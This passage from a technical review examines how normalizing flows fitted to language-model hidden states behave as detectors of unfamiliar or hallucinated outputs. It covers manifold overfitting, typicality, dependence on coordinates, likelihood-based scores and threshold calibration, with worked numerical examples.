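3. Compute each coordinate's mean and standard deviation on the training set alone, drop coordinates that never vary, and standardise the rest.
4. Initialise the flow close to the identity map.
5. Draw a batch of training vectors, pass them through the flow, and compute the mean negative log-likelihood from the outputs and log-determinants.
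6. Compute the gradient by backpropagation, cap its size, and update φ with an optimiser such as Adam.
7. After each pass over the data, compute the mean log-likelihood on the validation set. Save the parameters whenever it improves, and stop when it has not improved for several passes.
8. On the test set, compare the flow's mean log-likelihood with that of a single Gaussian, and check whether the outputs z look like independent standard Gaussian numbers.

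Two models' likelihoods are comparable only if both are computed in the same units. Standardising divides coordinate i by its standard deviation σᵢ, so the log-density in the original units is the flow's log-density minus Σᵢ log σᵢ. Leaving out this constant can make one model's log-likelihood look thousands of nats better than another's.

Storage can be a problem in the first step, since a billion hidden states with 2048 coordinates take up about 4.1 terabytes at two bytes per number. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, avoided storing all their hidden states by having the language model fill a fixed-size buffer, which they emptied once the density model had trained on its contents.

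### Why hidden states are hard to model

A few coordinates of a hidden state can be enormous. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports values up to 100,000 times larger than others in the same model. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear in two fixed coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and only at the starting token and the first full stop or line break. They stay nearly constant whatever the input. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) confirms this with an intervention. Setting the values to zero severely damages the model, but replacing them with their averages does little harm. So these coordinates dominate any distance or variance while carrying almost no information about the text.

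Massive activations also behave somewhat like a switch. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced them to a single channel in the input of one feed-forward layer. When that channel's value is extreme enough, the layer's output contains massive activations. The affected coordinates therefore tend to have two separate groups of values, which a smooth invertible map from a single Gaussian fits poorly.

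The remaining coordinates are strongly correlated. Studies of BERT, a language model from 2018, found that its vectors occupy a narrow cone instead of spreading evenly in all directions. In *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020) also found that the vectors of rare words lie farther from their neighbours. The average distance from a word's vector to its three nearest neighbours was 0.77 for the hundred most frequent words and 1.30 for the rarest group they measured. These were BERT's input vectors for words, not its hidden states. If hidden states follow the same pattern, a density model will rate text with rare words as atypical even when it is true.

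Hidden states from the same text are not independent samples, because each one contains information from the tokens before it. Suppose 1,000 answers have 100 tokens each, and the values of one hidden-state coordinate at two tokens of the same answer have an average correlation of 0.1. The coordinate's mean, estimated from all 100,000 tokens, is then only as precise as an estimate from about 9,200 independent tokens, since 100,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 9,200.

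With one vector per answer, data are scarcer still. A full covariance matrix in 4096 dimensions has 4096 × 4097 / 2, or about 8.4 million, free entries. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so one answer to each gives only 817 vectors. Their covariance matrix has a rank of at most 816, so the sample has no variance in at least 3280 orthogonal directions. A Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood would have zero width in those directions and infinite density on the training data.

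### Likelihood without limit

The same failure can occur with unlimited data if the hidden states lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Suppose h₁ is a standard Gaussian variable and h₂ is always zero. The flow f(h) = (h₁, h₂/s) models the data as a two-dimensional Gaussian with variances 1 and s². Its log-determinant is −log s, and its mean log-likelihood on the data is

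−log 2π − ½ − log s = −2.338 − log s

Shrinking s therefore raises the likelihood without limit. The last column of the table below shows a second model that shrinks s in the same way but wrongly assigns variance 4 to h₁.

| Second variance s² | Correct first variance (1) | Wrong first variance (4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.338 | −2.656 |
| 0.01 | −0.035 | −0.353 |
| 0.0001 | 2.267 | 1.949 |
| 0.000001 | 4.570 | 4.252 |

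At any given s², the correct model is better by 0.318. But the wrong model with s² = 0.0001 has a higher likelihood than the correct one with s² = 0.01. The likelihood may therefore rise only because the flow is getting narrower in the empty direction, while the distribution along the surface stays wrong.

*Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (2022) calls this manifold overfitting. Suppose the data equal −1 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. A model with a peak at each point can split probability between them in any proportion, such as 80 to 20, and its likelihood still goes to infinity as the peaks narrow. *Denoising Deep Generative Models* (2022) illustrates the problem with data on a curve in the plane, where a fitted density concentrates near the curve but assigns too much probability to the wrong part of it. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens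 of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), a survey, describes the general theorem that, under mild conditions, for any distribution on the surface, some sequence of full-dimensional densities approaches it while growing without limit everywhere on the surface. Maximum likelihood therefore permits a wrong answer, though training won't necessarily find one.

Normalisation makes the likelihood unbounded for some hidden states by confining them exactly to a surface with one dimension fewer than the full space. Many language models apply RMSNorm after the last layer, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Before the gains, every vector in 4096 dimensions has a norm of 64 (the square root of 4096). The gains stretch this sphere into an ellipsoid, which still has only 4095 dimensions. In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination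 Detection*, Park, Du and colleagues (2025) measured last-token norms at the final layer of around 140 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 300 to 330 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

States at earlier layers may lie close to a surface but not exactly on it. The best likelihood is then finite, but directions in which the states barely vary can dominate it. If the data have a standard deviation of 0.001 in some direction, a deviation of 0.01 in that direction lowers the log-likelihood under a well-fitted flow by ½ × 10², or 50. A deviation of three standard deviations in a meaningful direction with much more variation lowers it by only 4.5. The small deviations might be real signs of an abnormal state, or mostly rounding error from 16-bit arithmetic.

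### Remedies and their costs

Standardising puts all coordinates on the same scale, which helps the networks train, but it does not remove correlation. Two standardised coordinates with a correlation of 0.9999 have a variance of only 0.0001 along the direction in which they differ. Massive activations cause another problem. Suppose a coordinate equals 1,000 at one token in a hundred and varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 at the rest. Its standard deviation across all tokens is about 100, so after standardising, the ordinary tokens vary by only about 0.01, and the coordinate becomes a thin direction for nearly all the data. Luo and colleagues left out the beginning-of-sequence token, which removes one common source of these values and loses little information.

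Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions of greatest variance, so one can keep the first few hundred and fit the flow to the hidden states' coordinates along them. This reduces the amount of data needed and removes directions in which normal states never vary. Abnormal states might vary in those directions, however, so removing them can lose information. PCA also cannot remove a curved degeneracy. Points spread evenly around a circle have the same variance in every direction in the plane, so PCA finds no direction to drop even though the circle is one-dimensional.

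Another option is to add Gaussian noise to the training vectors, which gives them a true density in the full space. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on h₂ in the example above, the likelihood peaks at s = 0.1 instead of growing without bound. The flow then learns the density of noisy hidden states and loses any structure finer than the noise. The noise level also determines how heavily the score penalises vectors that leave the surface, so the detector depends on an arbitrary training choice. A threshold set on noisy vectors would be far too lenient for clean ones, because with 1,000 empty directions the noise lowers a vector's log-likelihood by about 500 units.

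When all vectors have the same norm, one can define the flow on the sphere itself. Ju, Nautiyal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching* for the normalised output vectors of vision-language models such as CLIP. Their base distribution is uniform on the sphere. They connect each base sample to a data vector by the shortest arc and train a network, by flow matching, to predict the velocity along it. To compute a log-density, they use Hutchinson's estimate of the trace and a solver that returns the point to the sphere after every step. This avoids the unbounded likelihood caused by the fixed norm, but the computed likelihood is approximate. The method also discards any information in the norm. Because it removes only one dimension, the density can still become extreme if the vectors occupy a thin band on the sphere.

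Early stopping protects against ordinary overfitting, in which the flow fits details of the training sample that new data do not share. With 817 training vectors, for instance, the hidden states of new answers will lie outside the flat region that the training vectors span, so the validation likelihood will fall sharply as the flow concentrates its density near that region. But if all hidden states lie on one surface, the validation vectors do too, so their likelihood keeps rising with that of the training vectors and early stopping never ends the training. A fixed limit on training steps would end it, but the scores would then depend on the limit, and a flow trained too briefly may fit poorly.

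### Why a trainable encoder can collapse

PCA is a fixed compression. It is tempting to replace it with a neural encoder and train the encoder and the flow together to maximise the likelihood of the compressed vectors, or codes. This can go badly wrong. The expected loss is now

H(codes) + KL(codes ‖ model)

The data no longer fix the first term, because the encoder determines the codes. Suppose the encoder turns a two-dimensional hidden state into the single number a · h₁, where h₁ is standard Gaussian. The entropy of the code is 1.419 + log a. Halving a lowers the loss by 0.693 without adding any information, and as a approaches zero, the codes collapse to a single point and the loss goes to minus infinity. If the encoder were an invertible part of the flow, its log-determinant would cancel the gain exactly, but a map from two numbers to one has no such determinant.

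Preventing the encoder from rescaling its output does not solve the problem. Suppose the encoder can only choose a direction to project the data onto, and the data have variance 1 in one direction and 0.01 in the other. A Gaussian fitted to the projected data has a mean log-likelihood of −1.419 for the wide direction and 0.884 for the narrow one. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the direction that preserves the least of the original data. *Flows for simultaneous manifold learning and density estimation* (2020) gives a similar toy example, in which maximizing likelihood gives the correct spread along a line when the line's angle is fixed but is unsuitable for choosing the angle.

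One solution is to add a reconstruction loss, which requires a decoder to recover the original vector from the code. In the 2020 experiments, training with both losses could still end in a pathological solution, depending on the starting point and the weights of the losses. *Lifting Architectural Constraints of Injective Flows* (2023) similarly found that only a sufficiently high reconstruction weight gave the desired result in its example. The more common solution is to train the encoder first with some other objective, then freeze it and train the flow on its outputs. The entropy of those outputs is then constant again, but the encoder's objective determines what information they retain.

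*Latent Sculpting for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Thapa Chhetri, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) used two stages to detect attacks in network traffic. The researchers trained an encoder to compress 71 features to 64 numbers, pulling normal traffic into a tight cluster and pushing known attacks beyond a margin. They then fitted a 16-layer masked autoregressive flow for ten passes over the data. The encoder's distance score alone caught at most 3 percent of infiltration attacks, a type absent from training. Adding the flow raised this to 97, 44 and 94 percent with three random seeds. The flow clearly added information, but the results varied so much that one training run isn't enough to evaluate the detector. The encoder also needed labelled attacks, so the method loses the main advantage of learning from normal examples alone.

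### Flows fitted to language-model vectors

Researchers have fitted flows to several kinds of vectors from language models, usually for purposes other than detection. Li and colleagues developed BERT-flow to improve measures of sentence similarity. Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, used a flow to choose codes that control the attributes of generated text. Tu and colleagues modelled compressed reasoning, and Luo and colleagues modelled hidden states themselves. The first three groups froze the encoder that produced the vectors while they trained the flow, and Luo and colleagues likewise took their data from an already trained language model.

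| | Vectors | Numbers per vector | Density model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Average of BERT's last two layers over a sentence | 768 or 1024 | Flow with additive coupling and random permutations | One pass, learning rate 0.001 |
| Bing and Shao | Codes for four text attributes | 128 | Conditional RealNVP, eight layers, 128-unit networks | 5,000 Adam steps, learning rate 0.001 |
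| Tu and colleagues | 64 vectors per piece of reasoning | 2560 | Five autoregressive blocks, then Qwen3-8B-Base | 100,000 examples, then two passes over the full dataset |
| Luo and colleagues | Hidden states at a middle layer | 2048 or 4096 | Continuous flow, 0.5 to 3.4 billion parameters | One pass over a billion states, learning rate 0.00005 |

BERT-flow adapts Glow, an image flow from 2018. Li and colleagues replaced Glow's learned mixing matrices with random permutations to avoid numerical errors, and its affine couplings with additive ones to simplify the model. They measured the cosine similarity of sentence pairs after the flow and compared it with human ratings. Across seven datasets, the rank correlation (on a scale where 100 is perfect) rose by an average of 5.9 points for the smaller BERT model and 8.2 for the larger. They had trained these flows on the sentences of the test sets,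 but without the ratings. With a flow trained on other sentences, the smaller model scored 58.6 on one main benchmark, slightly below its 59.0 without a flow.

Simpler transformations recovered much of the benefit. On that benchmark, using only BERT's last layer, the correlation was 47.3 with no processing, 55.5 after standardising, 63.5 after also removing the six strongest directions, and 65.6 with the flow. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) cites later criticism, including one report that BERT-flow did worse than plain averaging when similarity was measured by ordinary distance. *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Dense Retrieval* (2022) applied flows and whitening to BERT vectors for document search, both token by token and after combining the tokens. These studies all used the flow's output z as a better-behaved vector. They show that flows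 can be trained on such data, but do not test whether the log-likelihood identifies unusual sentences.

Bing and Shao tested a flow by sampling from it. Their frozen encoder summarises a restaurant review as a code for its sentiment, cuisine, tense and the writer's gender. The flow learned the distribution of codes for each combination of attributes, and a language model then generated text from a sampled code. A classifier found the requested attributes 57.2 percent of the time with GPT-2 and 70.0 percent with LLaMA-3.2 1B, against 42.5 percent by chance. A small network that predicted the average code for each combination did better, at about 67.7 and 81.7 percent.

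They attribute the gap to variation between reviews with the same attributes, which a flow reproduces and averaging removes. Another of their experiments with GPT-2 supports this, since averaging the codes of 256 real reviews raised accuracy to 68.1 percent. But the code of a single real review, which contains all that variation, gave 61.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.0 over three draws. Samples from a perfect flow should do about as well, so the flow's 57.2 percent suggests that it also fitted the distribution imperfectly, even with only 128 dimensions and 65,000 training reviews.

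To train a language model for latent reasoning, Tu and colleagues add the flow's negative log-likelihood to the usual loss for predicting the answer, with equal weight. They add noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the reasoning vectors, because the encoder always produces the same vectors for the same text. They first train the flow blocks with the language model frozen, then train everything except the encoder. Skipping the first stage lowered the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 84.4 to 81.5 percent, although the final loss was nearly the same.

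The full method raised average accuracy on five programming benchmarks from 55.8 to 68.8 percent. On the four benchmarks where ordinary fine-tuning was also tested on the same data, fine-tuning reached 67.5 percent and the flow reached 80.0. However, the likelihood of a reasoning vector may be a poor guide to whether the answer is right, and the paper states that "Latent likelihood is not a correctness oracle". Adding enough noise to make the vectors almost unrelated to the originals lowered accuracy on HumanEval only from 86.0 to 83.6 percent.

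### A generative model of a billion hidden states

In the largest experiment, Luo and colleagues addressed the shortage of data by collecting a billion hidden states from two Llama models, with about one and eight billion parameters, run over FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They standardised the states and trained a network by flow matching. For each hidden state h, they drew Gaussian noise ε and a number t between 0 and 1, and formed the mixture (1 − t)h + tε. The network took the mixture and t as input and learned to predict the velocity ε − h. To generate a new state, a solver starts from pure noise and follows the predicted velocities back to t = 0. The team calls this a diffusion model, and it is also a continuous flow with a Gaussian base. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one A100 graphics processor.

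The loss fell predictably as training compute increased. For the smaller Llama model, the team fitted the curve

loss = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Each 60-fold increase in C halves the distance to the floor of 0.52. The loss is the error in predicting velocities, not a negative log-likelihood, so the floor is not an estimate of the data's entropy.

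The team compared generated and real states using the Fréchet distance, which is based on the means and covariances of two sets of vectors. For the smaller Llama model, the distance between 50,000 generated and 50,000 real states fell from 0.68 with the smallest density model to 0.53 with the largest. The distance between two samples of real states was 0.22, so the largest density model was close to the real distribution but still measurably different. The Fréchet distance can also miss differences that don't affect means or covariances. In a second test, the team partly replaced the larger Llama model's hidden states with noise, used the density model to restore them, and fed the results back into the language model. The density model had evidently learned structure that the language model uses, since the restored states raised the language model's loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for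 reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for decomposing hidden states.

The density model treats each token's hidden state separately, so it cannot detect a state that is common overall but unusual given the preceding ones. Its training data also came from web text, which mixes true and false statements. Luo and colleagues suggest, by analogy with image models, that a high loss "might similarly flag unusual or out-of-distribution activations", but they did not test this. This loss would be the prediction error for one hidden state, averaged over several draws of noise. A log-density would require the trace integral, which they did not compute.

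## What a log-likelihood says about familiarity

Even a flow that fits the reference set perfectly can give an unfamiliar hidden state a high log-likelihood. In high dimensions, samples do not fall where the density is highest. Density also depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. Both problems are clearest in examples where we know the true density, because a poor fit can't be the cause.

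### The densest point is not a typical one

A standard Gaussian in 4096 dimensions assigns a vector z the log-density −3,764 − ½‖z‖², which is highest at the origin. A sample's squared norm is the sum of 4096 squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so it averages 4096 with a standard deviation of about 90. The norm itself is therefore nearly always within 2 or 3 of 64.

A typical sample thus has a log-density of about −5,812. The log-density at the origin is −3,764, which is 2,048 nats higher (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm), while the log-densities of samples have a standard deviation of only about 45. Samples almost never land near the origin, even though the density is higher there, because the region has so little volume. For example, the density on a thin shell of radius 32 is e¹⁵³⁶ times higher than on a shell of the same thickness at radius 64, but the inner shell's volume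 is smaller by a factor of 2⁴⁰⁹⁵, or about e²⁸³⁸, so a sample is about e¹³⁰² times less likely to fall in it.

A biased coin shows the same effect. If it lands heads 90 percent of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but almost every actual sequence has about 900 heads.

A high log-likelihood could easily mislead a detector that treats it as a sign of familiarity. Suppose we fit a whitening flow to the hidden states of single tokens, then use it to score the average hidden state of a 100-token answer. If the tokens were independent, the average would map to a vector with a norm of about 6.4, and its log-likelihood would be about 2,028 nats higher than a typical token's. The detector would rate the average as extremely familiar, although no hidden state in the reference set looks like it.

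Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed checking instead whether an input lies in the model's typical set. For a single vector, the typical set contains every h that satisfies

|−log p(h) − H| ≤ ε

where H is the entropy, or the average negative log-likelihood of samples, and ε is a chosen tolerance. For a standard Gaussian, the condition becomes ½|‖z‖² − d| ≤ ε, which describes a shell around the origin. With d = 4096 and ε = 100, the shell runs from a norm of 62.4 to 65.5. It holds about 97 percent of samples and excludes the origin.

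### Density is not frequency

A rare kind of data can also have a high density if it occupies a small enough volume. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) constructed an image in which about one pixel in a thousand is white and the rest are shades of black. The black pixels are spread over a volume of colour space 1,000 times larger than that of the white pixels, so both have the same density. A perfect density model would therefore not pick out the white pixels as anomalies, although a person would.

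In high dimensions, a rare kind of hidden state can have a far higher density than a common one if its cluster is narrow. Suppose one hidden state in a million belongs to a cluster in 4096 dimensions that is half as wide as the rest of the data in every direction. Its rarity lowers its log-density by 14 nats, but its narrowness raises it by 4096 · log 2, or 2,839 nats. The beginning-of-sequence token is the limiting case. No tokens precede it, so its hidden state is the same for every text, and a flow can raise the density there without limit.

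### Why the ranking depends on the coordinates

Doubling every hidden state lowers all log-densities equally, so it leaves their order unchanged. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) explain for particle physicists in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* that any invertible linear map, including standardisation, preserves this order because it stretches volume equally everywhere. A nonlinear map can change the order because it stretches some regions more than others.

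One example from the literature applies the map y = e⁻ˣ to a standard Gaussian variable x. The slope of this map has absolute value e⁻ˣ, so the density of y is the density of x multiplied by eˣ.

| x | Density of x | Density of y = e⁻ˣ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.242 | 0.089 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.399 |

In the original coordinate, 0 has the highest density of these values and 2 has the lowest. After the change, 0 and 2 have equal density, and 1 has the highest. The map is invertible, so x and y contain the same information.

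Le Lan and Dinh build a general argument on this fact. Their principle is that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, an anomaly detector should give the same result under any invertible encoding of the object. A perfect classifier satisfies this principle. They show that density-based methods violate it as badly as possible.

One such encoding is the triangular map from the proof by Papamakarios and colleagues, which makes the data uniform on a cube, so every point has density one in the new coordinates. Neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can then distinguish between points, because every log-density equals the average.

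Other maps can produce any ranking at all. Let s(h) be the density we would like each point to have, where s is continuous and stays above some positive number. We leave all coordinates but the last unchanged and replace the last one with

h′_d = ∫₀^{h_d} p(h₁, …, h_{d−1}, t) / s(h₁, …, h_{d−1}, t) dt

The Jacobian is triangular, and its determinant is p(h)/s(h). Dividing the old density by this determinant gives s(h). Changing one of the 4096 coordinates is therefore enough to give anomalies a high density and normal points a low one.

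Requiring the new coordinates to follow a standard Gaussian does not help. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, in two or more dimensions, one can swap a typical point with an atypical one without changing the overall distribution. They first make the distribution uniform. Then they rotate a small ball by half a turn at its core and progressively less towards its surface, which exchanges two points without changing any volumes. Finally, they undo the first step. Two flows can therefore assign identical densities to all hidden states and still map different ones close to the origin of the base space.

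The puzzle about the origin depends partly on the choice of coordinates. If we describe a vector by its length r and its direction, the density gains a factor of r⁴⁰⁹⁵. It then falls to zero at the origin and peaks at a length of about 64, where the samples are.

Kasieczka and colleagues also tested the effect with trained models. Their normal data were two-dimensional standard Gaussian samples, and their anomalies had a mean of 1 in each coordinate. A continuous flow detected the anomalies reasonably well in the original coordinates. It failed after a map that made the normal data uniform, and it ranked anomalies as more normal than the normal data after the map tanh(x + 2). A classifier trained to separate normal data from a mixture containing 10 percent anomalies worked equally well in all three cases. They describe these maps as contrived, but report a smaller but noticeable effect with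 realistic collider data.

### Does a fixed representation solve the problem?

One reply is that flows are fitted to hidden states in the coordinates of the trained network that produced them, and the densities have a definite order in those coordinates. The network's design also gives some reason to prefer them. Its layers multiply hidden states by matrices, so adjusting the matrices could compensate for a linear change of coordinates, but usually not for a nonlinear one. Linear changes do not affect the order of the densities anyway.

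This narrows the choice but doesn't settle it, because many models apply RMSNorm before those matrices, so the layers receive a rescaled version of the hidden state. Switching from the raw vector to the rescaled one is a nonlinear change that can reorder the scores. Shrinking massive activations with a logarithm can also reorder them, for the same reason.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that even if a representation contained only relevant information, with one meaningful variable per axis, stretching each axis separately could still distort the densities. They prove that a harmful representation always exists, but not that training tends to produce one, and they acknowledge that practitioners rarely tamper with their features. Still, fixing the coordinates only makes the density ranking reproducible. It doesn't guarantee that the ranking matches what people would call unfamiliar.

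The evidence from other networks is mixed. *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (Shao, Song and Ermon, 2020) modelled the features inside a classifier and found that its errors tended to occur where the features had low probability. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the features of a classifier trained only on normal classes are fundamentally mismatched to recognising unfamiliar data. A language model might have a similar problem, because training it to predict the next token does not directly reward separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

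Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection of unfamiliar data without some assumption about those data. For example, any detector that accepts 95 percent of normal data will flag none of the unfamiliar data if they all come from the region it accepts.

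### Scores from a flow

The simplest score is the negative log-likelihood:

s(h) = −log p(h)

It misses unfamiliar vectors in regions denser than the typical set, such as the averaged hidden state above.

The typicality score measures the distance from the expected log-likelihood in either direction:

s(h) = |−log p(h) − H|

Nalisnick and colleagues estimate H by averaging over the training set, which worked much better in their experiments than averaging over samples from the model. To score a batch of M inputs, they average the negative log-likelihoods before subtracting H. For 100 independent vectors from the Gaussian above, this reduces the standard deviation from 45 to 4.5, so the test can detect much smaller deviations. Tokens from one answer are not independent, so averaging over them would reduce the standard deviation less. The test misses any data whose typical set lies inside the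 model's. It can also wrongly flag normal data that are unusually likely, such as stock phrases.

A third option is to ignore the log-determinant and use the norm in the base space:

s(h) = ‖f(h)‖, or |‖f(h)‖ − √d| to catch short vectors too

Neither version detects a vector with a typical length but an abnormal direction. By the swapping argument, the norm also depends on which of many equally good flows training finds.

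A likelihood ratio compares the flow with a second density, called the background model:

s(h) = log p_bg(h) − log p(h)

A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio, so this score does not depend on the coordinates. Plain density scoring is the special case with a uniform background, and a distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates is not uniform in another. The ratio makes the assumption about the background explicit, but the background still has to be chosen. For hidden states, it could be a flow fitted to general web text, with the reference flow fitted to checked answers. Features that are equally unusual under both models, such as rare words, would then largely cancel. The background could also be a density fitted to untruthful answers, if labelled examples exist. The ratio can miss data that resemble neither model. With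 a reference mean of 0, a background mean of 1 and variance 1 for both, the score is h − ½, so h = −10 gets a very low score and looks exceptionally normal, although both models give it almost no density.

A goodness-of-fit test asks whether f(h) looks like a sample from the base distribution. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, make this possible for a single input by treating the d coordinates of z as d separate draws from a one-dimensional standard Gaussian. They sort the coordinates from smallest, z₍₁₎, to largest, z₍d₎, and compute the Anderson-Darling statistic:

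A² = −d − Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/d) · [log Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + log(1 − Φ(z₍d+1−i₎))]

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The statistic averages 1 for true Gaussian samples and grows if the coordinates have the wrong mean, spread or shape. A second statistic looks for patterns in the order of the coordinates. It is the standard deviation of their power spectrum divided by its mean, which is about 1 for independent coordinates and higher when some frequencies dominate. The method converts each statistic to its quantile among held-out normal examples and takes the larger of the two quantiles as the score. Across 19 kinds of image corruption, the average AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.59 for the log-likelihood.

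Those gains may not carry over to hidden states. Images have neighbouring pixels, and some abnormal images left checkerboard patterns in z. The coordinates of a hidden state have no natural order, so the spectrum may reveal little. The Anderson-Darling statistic ignores order, so it misses any vector whose values are normally distributed as a collection but sit in the wrong coordinates.

The table compares the five scores on four vectors in 4096 dimensions. The reference distribution is a standard Gaussian and the flow is the identity map. The background model is the same Gaussian with the mean of its first coordinate moved to 3.

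| Vector | Negative log-likelihood | Typicality | Norm | Likelihood ratio | Anderson-Darling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sample with z₁ = 0 | 5,812 | 0 | 64.0 | −4.5 | about 1 |
| Origin | 3,764 | 2,048 | 0 | −4.5 | 1,582 |
| All coordinates equal to 1 | 5,812 | 0 | 64.0 | −1.5 | 4,152 |
| Ordinary sample moved to z₁ = 3 | 5,816.5 | 4.5 | 64.1 | 4.5 | about 1 |

Only the Anderson-Darling statistic clearly flags the vector of ones, and only the likelihood ratio flags the last vector. The last case is the most worrying for hallucination detection. Suppose all false answers were shifted by three standard deviations along one direction. A linear probe that had learned the direction would reach an AUROC of 0.98. The negative log-likelihood would reach about 0.53, even with a perfect density model, because random variation in the other 4095 directions hides the shift. Compressing to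 128 dimensions would raise this to about 0.65 if the compression kept that direction. The negative log-likelihood is much better at detecting a diffuse change. If false answers were just 5 percent more spread out in all 4096 directions, a threshold with a false-positive rate of 5 percent would catch over 99 percent of them.

Some methods combine several quantities. Density of States Estimation, or DoSE, uses normal data to fit separate one-dimensional densities to the log-likelihood, the log-density of z and the log-determinant. Its score is minus the sum of the three resulting log-densities. It can miss an OOD input if each quantity is ordinary by itself. WAIC trains several flows and scores an input by the mean of their log-likelihoods minus the variance, with low scores counting as OOD. The variance term doesn't help when the flows agree about an unfamiliar input, and Bomatter and colleagues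 found that the variances for normal and OOD images overlapped heavily.

### From a score to a decision

To set a threshold, one scores n reference examples that played no part in fitting the flow. The training examples are unsuitable because a flow tends to give them higher log-likelihoods than new data, so a threshold based on them would flag too many normal inputs. A new input with score s then gets the p-value

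p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the input if p is at most α, the false-positive rate the user will tolerate. With 999 held-out examples and α = 0.05, it flags an input when 49 or fewer of them score as high or higher. If the new input and the held-out examples are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance of a false alarm is at most α. This holds for any score and any flow, even one that fits badly.

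The guarantee is an average over possible held-out sets. With 999 examples, the false-positive rate of one particular threshold will usually lie between about 3.6 and 6.4 percent. Bomatter and colleagues prove a bound for their combined score that holds for most individual held-out sets. They use half the set to put the two statistics on a common scale and the other half to calibrate the maximum. With probability at least 1 − δ, the false-positive rate is no higher than

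α + 4√(log(4/δ)/n) + √(log(2/δ)/n)

This guarantee is very loose at realistic sample sizes. For α = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and n = 5,000, it allows a false-positive rate of almost 20 percent, and bringing that within one percentage point of α would take about a million examples. The actual rates in the experiments were close to the intended ones. Applying the counting rule to the second half alone would also give a tighter average guarantee.

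For generated text, detectors should be calibrated per answer. If a detector has a 5 percent false-alarm rate per token and the tokens are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 99 percent of normal 100-token answers. One can instead take the highest token score in each answer and set the threshold for it on held-out answers.

All these guarantees assume that the normal data stay the same. A new topic, language, system prompt or model version can shift the hidden states of good answers, and the old threshold may then flag most of them. Calibration also doesn't limit missed detections. A score drawn at random would satisfy the same false-positive guarantee while detecting only 5 percent of OOD inputs.

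### Testing whether the flow fits

A calibrated threshold can hide a bad fit. In the earlier example, a whitening flow models two groups of one-dimensional hidden states, centred at −3 and 3, as a single Gaussian. We can compute each state's p-value as the probability, under that Gaussian, that a sample lies at least as far from the mean. If the Gaussian fit well, the p-values of held-out data would be uniform between 0 and 1. Instead they cluster around 0.34, and fewer than 0.1 percent are below 0.05. Recalibrating on held-out data would correct the false-positive rate, but the empty point midway between the groups would still be scored as the most normal.

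In *Making Generative Models Know What They Don’t Know via Hypothesis Testing*, Kurscheidt and Vergari turn this kind of check into a formal test. They compute p-values from statistics of z on a held-out dataset and test whether these p-values are uniform. They also use recalibrated p-values to score single inputs, but report that these are useful only if the flow fits well enough.

Baumgartner, de Souza da Silva and Urteaga (2026), in *Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space*, similarly use one test for both purposes. Their flow uses the preceding observations to map each observation to a vector z, and training forces these vectors to follow simple linear dynamics over time. Once the predicted mean is subtracted and the result rescaled, the vectors should be independent standard Gaussian samples. They check this with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures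 the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, on the training sequence to decide whether the flow is ready for use and on new data to find anomalies. This could suit the sequence of hidden states in an answer because it accounts for context. But Nalisnick and colleagues point out that tests based on empirical distributions lose power exponentially as the dimension grows, and an answer may have only 100 tokens, each with a 4096-dimensional hidden state.

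With enough test data, though, every fitted model fails a goodness-of-fit test. In *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models*, Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues (2026) fitted a Gaussian to samples from a standard Gaussian, so the model had exactly the right form. Standard tests still rejected it once the test set grew larger than the training set. The fitted mean and variance are slightly wrong, so the KL divergence between the true and fitted distributions averages about 1/N_train, and each test point adds about that much evidence against the model.

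The problem is worse for models of hidden states because these models have many more parameters. If hidden states in 4096 dimensions were Gaussian, a full-covariance Gaussian fitted to a million of them would still have a KL divergence of about 4 nats from the true distribution. An ideal test could detect that difference from a handful of vectors. A rejection alone is therefore weak evidence about whether a flow is good enough for detection. The size and location of the misfit matter more.

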